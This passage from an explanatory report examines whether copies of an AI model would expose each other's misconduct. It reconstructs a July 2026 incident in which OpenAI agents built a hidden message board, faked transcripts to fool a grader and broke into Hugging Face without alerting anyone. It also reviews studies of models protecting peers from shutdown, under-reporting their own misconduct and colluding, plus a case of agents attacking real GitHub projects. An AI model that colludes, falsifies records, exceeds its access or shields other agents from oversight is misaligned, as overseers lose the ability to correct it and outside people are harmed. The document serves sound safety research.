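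Shared beliefs can have the same effect. Many people in the Soviet germ weapons program thought the Americans were cheating too, which gave them the same reason not to object. Dependence can also make leaks more likely. Grimes suggested that if a conspiracy gets rid of members, the survivors might panic and become more likely to talk.

Still, a large human organisation contains people with different consciences, grudges and opportunities. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, whistleblowers seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons in at least 87 percent of cases, and they suffered retaliation in more than half. Most employees would probably not take that risk, but an organisation with 30,000 employees is more likely than a small one to include someone who would.

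Copies of an AI model differ much less than people do. They differ only in their tasks, conversations and some randomness in how they produce text. If one copy would stay silent about a covert program after seeing certain evidence, another copy that sees the same evidence may well stay silent too.

Suppose 100,000 copies of a model know a secret, and each has on average a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it. If they leak independently, the expected number of leaks is ten, and the chance of no leaks is about 1 in 22,000.

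Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that training has left the whole model disposed to leak. If so, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking; otherwise, no copy ever will. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of leaks is still ten, but there is now a 10 percent chance of about 100 leaks and a 90 percent chance of none. The chance of any leak falls from near certainty to about 10 percent.

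| Copies that know | Chance of a leak if copies are independent | Chance of a leak if they share a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 10% |

In this example, a hundred copies are about as likely to leak the secret as a hundred independent people with the same average leak rate. Beyond about 10,000 copies, adding more barely raises the chance of a leak, because the remaining uncertainty is about the model they all share.

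The result depends heavily on the assumption that the other kind of model never leaks. If each of its copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking, the overall chance of at least one leak among 100,000 copies would be about 67 percent instead of 10 percent. Such rare leaks could come from an unusual task, an odd conversation or a mistake. A shared disposition therefore protects a secret held by very many copies only if it is extremely reliable. Experiments are needed to measure how reliable it is in real models.

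Because the copies share a disposition, silence from some of them is also evidence about the rest. If the first 5,000 copies in the example say nothing, the model is very probably the kind that never leaks, and the chance that any of the other 95,000 will leak drops below 1 in 1,000. Ross makes a similar point about people who have already kept quiet for years. But in Grimes's formula, past silence doesn't affect the chance of a leak next year.

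Developers can also learn from a test in which no copy leaks. If they put 3,000 copies in a test situation and the model is disposed to leak, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one copy will do so. If none does, the developers know not to rely on copies of that model to inform on each other. This works only if the copies behave in the test as they would in a real case. No government could test its scientists this way to find out which of them would defect.

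Developers who wanted AI systems to report misconduct would therefore gain more from using different models than from running more copies of one. If ten models each had an independent 10 percent chance of being disposed to leak, and enough copies of each knew the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 65 percent. But models trained on similar data by similar methods would probably not have fully independent dispositions, so the chance would be lower.

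## Many AI agents acting together: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took part in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. Nearly all the agents were instances of the same model, and they organised the attack on a message board they had made themselves.

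Much of what outsiders know comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

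### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

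The test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the flaw offers no way to reach the flag, though they had not intended this in any task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Some agents had large enough budgets to keep working for days.

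### How isolated agents began to write to each other

The sandboxes shared only a store from which agents could install software. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes.

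The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. But the agents could still create folders, and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes how they began using folder names as messages.

The model kept what it had learned while the old board existed, even after that board was erased. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model trained during that period, and that its training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication.

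The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent noticed other agents using the store and posted a request for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, which it had worked out was impossible. One agent that found the board later wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the board began, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

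By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The messages were written in clipped phrases joined by underscores. Agents asked for help, shared results, assigned work and apologised for false alarms. They also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could send HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to reject a plan, but the others did not always obey. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

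### From cheating to a break-in

Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked on every task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They could calculate the flags instead of capturing them. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags for full marks, and nothing they did afterwards could improve their scores.

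Instead, the agents set up large projects to fool the grader they imagined. A newer agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but a much larger budget, took over its notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some projects needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own test result. One agent that hesitated received a message urging it to keep its promise because the result "saves hundreds".

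The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, as agents looked there for material that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on the servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. They copied private data and source code.

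At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, the intruders were inside its systems for about two and a half days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says the attack lasted six days, which is closer to how long the whole board lasted.

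### Who noticed, and by what sign

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Alert about agents probing OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the board, and let the test run |
| 4–5 July | The software store crashed | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
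| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected unusual activity | It shut the intruders out and told the public on 16 July |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI staff therefore saw the board twice before the outage but did not stop the agents either time. The American embassy's early report on Dimona also led to no action after someone filed it under the wrong heading. In both cases, the information did not reach the people in the organisation who would have understood it.

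Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly blamed the break-in on an autonomous system of AI agents, and said the company had used its own AI to detect it. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised them. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

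Meanwhile, between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

The agents' activity, which would be called mobilization in a state program, exposed them. They overloaded a server, probed networks and used credentials in odd ways. Their paperwork, meaning what they wrote as they worked, was far more revealing, but nobody was reading it systematically. OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the comparison probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked.

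The agents mainly tried to deceive the grader, and sometimes automatic security checks. They did not try very hard to hide from people. Their clearest attempts to mislead humans were small, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well such agents could hide if they tried harder. Cotra, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

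### Objections, refusals and reports

Some agents objected. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. OpenAI quotes others, including one that reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop transfers of private data, but in the message it quotes, an agent only declines to join in.

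None of this stopped the attack. Most agents that noticed a problem carried on, and one gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation.

One objection did work. An agent had found a usable email account on a computer the agents had broken into, and it asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The vetoing agent's handle differed by only one capital letter from that of the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials. If they were the same agent, it was willing to break into a company's servers but objected to sending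 a misleading email.

No agent alerted a human, and in all the transcripts the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." A third raised an alarm about a private key it had found, but on the board rather than to a human.

This silence would not be surprising from a group of people. By Grimes's formula, 1,200 people would have only about a 0.4 percent chance of a leak in five days, even at the highest of his three leak rates. But five days is a long time for such agents, whose transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). They were also watching a crime in progress, which is a stronger reason to speak up than an old secret.

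The lack of an official way to report probably also mattered. Pasechnik could not safely speak until he was abroad on a business trip. The agents had no reporting button, but they had internet access and had discussed sending an email. Sending a warning from a hijacked account would have broken rules too, though they were already breaking many. The investigators found that even the agents that complained of having no way to report did not look for one, which suggests that the missing button does not fully explain the failure to report.

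### Why the agents left paperwork

Instances of one model share their training, but beyond that each has only the information that has appeared in its own task. If one instance finds a password, the others cannot use it until the first writes it somewhere they can read. Human conspirators can talk in a park and leave no record, but these agents could communicate only in text that passed through OpenAI's computers.

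The agents also needed writing to pass knowledge from one agent to the next. As its budget ran down, PHASEONE10841 compressed its notes into a file for its successor. Sometimes an agent's sandbox reset and wiped its recent memory. After one reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending.

As the group grew, it created more records to control its members, much as the terrorist groups Shapiro studied did. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check the signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. The signatures made orders more trustworthy and gave any later investigator better evidence of who had given each order.

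Copies of a model can coordinate to some extent without writing anything down, because they tend to have the same ideas. PHASEONE10841 started its board without knowing that other agents had started one five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. The investigators noticed that agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the readers were so similar to the writers. A plan that only requires each agent to take the obvious next step might therefore leave little trace. The plan in this incident depended on facts that no agent could have guessed, such as working credentials, so the agents had to write those down.

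### Falsified transcripts

The agents wanted to falsify their transcripts because they expected the grader to read them. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, since the grader might find that moment in the transcript and reject even a convincing capture later. At least a dozen agents worked on ways to tamper with the transcripts and shared their results on the board. By 11 July they could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another.

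At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those the investigators examined, contain falsified steps. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command returning a made-up word. They found no agent that had used falsification to hide part of the attack. An agent also had to prepare the falsification in steps that its transcript recorded. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought. Many also tried to erase earlier transcript entries, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

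If agents can falsify their transcripts, this mainly weakens clean transcripts as evidence. An agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so a transcript that shows misconduct is still good evidence of it. Suppose 10 percent of agents misbehave, and a monitor catches 95 percent of them from accurate transcripts without flagging any innocent ones. An agent with a clean transcript then has about a 0.6 percent chance of having misbehaved. If half of the misbehaving agents can make their transcripts look clean, that chance rises to about 5.5 percent.

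Other records can make up for some of this loss. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for their source. They traced 93 to the exact step that produced them and six more to a particular agent or its script. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from logs outside OpenAI. An agent that wanted to hide its part in the attack would have to change its own transcript, the board and those logs so that they still agreed, and some of these records, like Hugo Junkers's memorandum, were held by someone else.

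The investigators' first search for deception, however, missed all the falsified steps. They learned of these steps only on their third visit to OpenAI. Even the final search missed some of PHASEONE10841's, so the true share is probably above 7 percent.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding that falsified output appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document addresses the disagreement.

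### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. That period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out most of the earlier boards and the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers, and the investigators could not ask how training had produced the behaviour.

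Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90 percent of activity on the main board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the computers that hosted it, so the agents could have altered it before it was copied. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

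OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge thinking, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law require companies to accept independent investigations of serious incidents.

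The investigators' greatest difficulty was that there was far too much text for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The instances made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One wrote up the case in which an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description, but did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second instance, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch either instance lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

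## Whether copies of one model would inform on each other

None of the agents in the July 2026 incident alerted a human, though most of them could see what the others were doing. In human organisations, people in that position have sometimes exposed the secret. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems ever would, and the answer may be different for copies of one model than for a group of different models.

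### What a copy would gain

Regulators break up price-fixing cartels by treating a member who informs more leniently than the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a cartel of European truck makers. MAN revealed the cartel to the European Commission and escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros, while the Commission fined the group 2.93 billion. Every member of a cartel therefore has to worry that another will confess first.

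Leniency and rewards work on human conspirators because each person can be punished or rewarded separately. If an instance of an AI model reports that other instances are misbehaving, the developer will probably retrain or withdraw the model, which affects the informer too. Punishing or sparing one instance means little when most instances end with their task anyway. A reward doesn't help much either if all the copies want the same outcome, because each gets what it wants when any of them succeeds.

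Copies may also be able to predict each other. Suppose two conspirators each lose 1 point if both stay silent. If only one reports, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. If both report, each loses 6. If the two are strangers, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But two copies with the same evidence will tend to make the same choice. An instance that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice does better by staying silent if it is more than two-thirds sure that the copy will choose as it does. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, and it is unclear how far current models follow it.

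The weakest part of this case is the assumption that copies share goals. They share the same weights, but a goal can refer to whoever holds it. If every instance wants a high score on its own task, their aims differ, and one might gain by exposing another. The July agents could have behaved like rivals, since each was taking its own test, but they mostly cooperated.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

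Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can arrange AI systems so that they don't collude, even if none of the systems is trustworthy. The argument first appeared in a technical report from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Drexler restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

On this account, collusion is easiest among a few similarly trained systems whose tasks don't conflict, and who can communicate freely, observe each other over many rounds, and succeed even if one or two refuse to join. It becomes harder as these conditions weaken.

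Drexler applies this to systems that answer questions. Several different models propose answers, and others look for faults in them. Each gets only the information its task needs, which in effect compartments the possible conspirators. A model trying to pass off a deceptive answer would need every critic to go along with it, and would have no safe way to find out whether they would. Competition and criticism also improve the answers, which gives developers an ordinary reason to build systems like this.

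Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of AI systems colluding don't refute him. The July agents worked under nearly all the conditions that make collusion easy: most were copies of one model, they could write to each other, and the attack did not need every agent to join.

Drexler makes a weaker claim about copies. In a 2022 online exchange about the argument, he accepted that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and that their answers to different questions may support each other. He said designers should therefore treat any number of copies as a single source for some purposes. But he thought some restrictions would work even on copies. If they can't communicate, they can't coordinate on anything that depends on new information, and without a shared clock they can't time their actions together. Overseers can also run a copy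 repeatedly from a saved point to test its story.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that anyone relying on the plan underestimates systems much smarter than its designers. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he expects them to find a way to cooperate, perhaps one the designers never considered.

AIs could cooperate against humans without sharing the same goals. Two AIs that want to remake the world in different ways could both prefer to remove the humans and then toss a coin for control, if humans would otherwise switch them both off. Exactly opposite goals might prevent such a bargain, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can train goals that precisely. The AIs might not need to communicate either, since each could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. Humans could not join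 this arrangement, because they can't predict the AIs well enough.

Yudkowsky allowed that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he asked what those systems could achieve before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that these systems could help people design and test defences to limit the damage stronger systems could do later. He also complained that people were dismissing a promising approach without an explicit argument that collusion is inevitable.

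Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree more sharply about future systems than present ones. Yudkowsky's reply holds only if AIs can predict each other accurately with almost no communication, and the July agents still depended on written messages. Drexler's proposal works only if people keep control of what the systems can tell each other, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

### Paying agents to report

Some researchers want to reward agents for reporting. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first agent to hand over logs of a forbidden agreement should escape any penalty, and that those that report later should get smaller benefits. Developers could also add agents that only look for collusion and earn a bounty when an overseer confirms a report. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) works out a version for robots and similar agents. The informer supplies encrypted evidence and a deposit, which it forfeits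 if the report is malicious. The scheme hides the informer's identity among the other agents, so that colluders cannot retaliate.

These schemes suit agents that last a long time and have interests of their own. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can easily reset or copy an agent, which erases its record and makes threats of future punishment less credible. Agents might also file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Among copies with a common goal, a reward to one would benefit the whole group.

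Idowu and colleagues also recommend using models with different designs, training and developers, because copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without discussing it. They cite experiments in which agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they were more varied.

### What a fresh copy does

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when one member of a colluding pair is replaced. Two agents running the same model each check a piece of software, then accept or reject the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can send each other only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct, so accepting usually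 earns more. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept.

After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history, then restarted the pair from that history with one thing changed. The experiment used 15 saved histories for each of three models.

| Share of rounds or verdicts | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept, in pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
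| Both accept, after a notice that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Old agent accepts beside a new copy, reward ended | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| New copy accepts, reward ended | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about copies. The old agent and the new one are the same model, but only the old one has a memory of colluding. The new copy followed the rules every time, even with a partner that kept breaking them. Wiping both agents' memories also ended the collusion in every case. Collusion among these copies therefore depended on each copy's memory, and a new copy did not automatically join in.

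The new copies resisted collusion only because there was no reward. When Cahyono left the reward in place, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Bringing in a different model didn't prevent this. Across all mixed pairs, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs with one old agent and started in 38 of 90 with two new ones. This is some evidence against relying on diversity alone, though most of Drexler's other conditions were missing, since the agents had no opposing tasks and could see each other's verdicts over many rounds.

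Cahyono also had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner, another copy of the model, had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent said no. The colluding agents had just broken a rule by accepting 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but in all 60 answers they truthfully told the auditor that it had not arrived.

All this evidence concerns a mild offence. Cahyono calls the agents' first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule they could not satisfy. Once complete logs could be sent, colluding agents rejected faulty work almost as reliably as new agents did. The auditor also asked a direct question with a factual answer. An agent that answers truthfully when asked may still never volunteer the information, and the July agents had no auditor to ask them.

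### Volunteering a report

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often models volunteer reports of their own misconduct. They gave four models 150 tasks designed to tempt them. Some tasks included a hint or an apparently leaked answer to a maths or science problem, and others invited the model to base its advice on a user's age or another personal trait. The model could report itself to an AI or human monitor at any point. A separate model, GPT-5, then read each transcript and decided whether a report had been warranted.

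When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16 percent of warranted cases on average. Requiring them to use one of the monitoring tools raised the figure to about 87 percent. Tying their evaluation to using a tool raised it to 147 percent, meaning they filed more reports than there were warranted cases. The extra reports concerned minor misconduct or none. Golchin and Wetter say that the models did not report severe misconduct under any of these conditions.

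That last result may partly reflect how problems were labeled. In one case that GPT-5 rated as severe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported itself but described the problem as minor. The models also preferred lenient monitors. When Golchin and Wetter let them choose among junior, senior and lead human monitors whose descriptions differed only in title, they sent the most reports to the junior monitors and almost none to the lead ones.

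Golchin and Wetter interpret the low rate as unwillingness, because these models are good at using tools. But a model might also fail to recognise that it has done something wrong, or misjudge how serious it was. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that an instance would come forward unprompted. The results also cover only a model's reports of its own misconduct, so they don't directly show how often it would report another instance.

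Agents sometimes report people. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two tests of this. SnitchBench shows an agent evidence of serious harm and counts how often it contacts the authorities or the media. WhistleBench also counts unauthorised notes that the agent leaves in files, and varies the agent's instructions, its tools and how the task presents the moral issue. In both tests the agent comes across someone else's wrongdoing, but in July most of the agents that could have reported the attack were taking part in it, so an instance that reported it would have had much more to explain.

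### Protecting colleagues

An instance that informs on another may cause it to be shut down, and models sometimes resist the shutdown of other AI agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), tested eight models by having each evaluate another agent or manage the server that held the agent's files. In one scenario, the model scored 20 of the other agent's answers, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's removal. The answers were bad enough that an honest evaluator would fail the agent.

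The models learned from a company file or a stored memory how well they had worked with the other agent. Nobody asked them to protect it, but all eight did at least some of the time, by inflating scores, switching off the shutdown setting or copying the agent's files to another server. They did it more for cooperative partners, and the highest rate was 99 percent. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some cheated in their grading only when they thought nobody was watching.

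*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a follow-up study, suggests that the models are reluctant to get any colleague removed, not just another AI. It repeated the tests on five of the models and found the same general pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. For four models, it also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the models protected the human about as much as the AI. If so, they would also be poor informers against human conspirators.

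Anyone who read the chain of thought could often detect the protection easily. In 99 percent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason. Some models, especially two Claude models, also openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. A developer who sees an open refusal at least knows that something is wrong.

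### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report itself. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, began with about 400 pairs of examples per model, in which an agent did a user's task while secretly pursuing another task. They inserted a call to a tool named "report_scheming" next to each action that served the secret task. They then trained three models on these examples, so that the models would habitually report misconduct as they committed it. They did not try to make the models honest or change their goals.

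After the training, GPT-4.1 completed its secret task undetected in 6 percent of attempts across 15 new test environments, down from 56 percent. The rate fell from 33 to 14 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41 to 9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training also worked in scenarios where nobody had told the agent to misbehave. In one, an agent leaked confidential information to a competitor and reported itself.

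Lee and colleagues then looked for prompts that would suppress self-reports, and found that describing the secret task as routine compliance work made them less common. Combining self-reports with a separate monitor worked best, because prompts that got past one usually did not get past the other. They also describe confessions, a method in which the model gives an account of its conduct after it has finished and is rewarded for that account separately from the answer. The model can then admit to cheating without losing its reward for the answer.

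The similarity of copies helps the overseers here, because training a model puts the habit of reporting into every instance, whereas a government had to persuade Soviet scientists to talk one at a time. But a description that stops one instance from reporting will probably stop the others too. The models in this study are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and they learned to report their own actions rather than those of other instances.

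### Offering a deal

Pasechnik had somewhere safe to go when he decided to talk. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering AI systems something comparable. A schemer is an AI that hides its own goals and sabotages work that might reveal them. The proposal concerns schemers too weak to have a realistic chance of taking control. These AIs could demonstrate their hidden abilities, point out security flaws, or reveal the secret signals by which instances agree to overlook each other's misconduct.

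Such an AI might accept because its alternatives are poor. It probably won't succeed alone, and developers will soon replace it with a more capable model whose goals may differ. Redwood Research argues that humans have an advantage over that successor as partners because they already exist and can negotiate openly. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees could also sign a contract on the AI's behalf, since it cannot sign one itself.

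It is unclear whether a deal with one copy would bind the others, a question raised in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of the terms in later prompts, or training the model on documents about the deal. If the copies share a goal, this is more like settling with the whole group than giving one defector asylum. No copy has to betray the others, so the argument that copies gain nothing by informing no longer applies. But if the terms don't appeal to one copy, they probably won't appeal to the rest.

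The little evidence on payment is discouraging. Transformer reports that Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In one version, an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the offer more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish did, which suggests that having someone to complain to mattered more to that model than being paid.

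Payment can also encourage scheming or false confessions. In an example from Transformer, an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could give a model a reason to scheme and save the evidence. A harmless model might also claim to be a schemer to get the money, much as Curve Ball invented mobile weapons laboratories. Redwood Research would therefore pay only AIs that really were scheming and could help.

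### Why an AI might not believe the offer

A defector can see that he has reached another country, but an AI informant stays on computers that belong to the people making the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls this a very vulnerable position, because humans control so much of what an AI sees and believes. The AI will also normally forget the negotiation, while the developer keeps the transcript and can use anything the AI revealed.

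Developers have also given AIs good reason to be suspicious. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and a tester might well invent a reward for confessing. Forethought proposes that companies adopt an early policy stating when they intend to be honest with their models. Transformer describes a related idea, in which a special tag would mark genuine offers and models that researchers deceive in safety tests would receive compensation. Either approach would require giving up some useful tests, and would work only if the model believed the company was following the policy.

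Even a believable offer may not appeal to an AI. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Transformer interviewed, points out that an AI that admits to bad goals gives its developer a reason to modify it or take it out of use. Human informers can usually expect to survive confessing and remain the same people. To accept the offer, the AI would have to value a payment to a foundation more than remaining as it is.

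*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on a promise about the distant future. Some reports about other instances would allow such a deal. If an instance says another has hidden a stolen password in a file, the developer can check the file and pay the same day. A confession about motives is much harder to check, and Redwood Research expects to hold most of the money in escrow until there are better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

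## Two incidents reconstructed from records: the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

The next two cases, which also happened during tests of hacking skill, came to light without informers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute noticed odd network traffic leaving its computers. The same month, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts and eventually found break-ins up to seven months old. Both then investigated the models with methods that nobody can use on a human suspect, such as rerunning a decision with different evidence.

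### A test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs also took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

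AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It left the internet open so that agents could download tools and the test would show what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

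Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which a Mythos 5 agent first tried the intended methods without success. It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there belonged to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code, the agent created fake accounts to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out.

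### How the attack came to light

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had found the malicious submission, stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, so it relied on its general security system to detect the activity.

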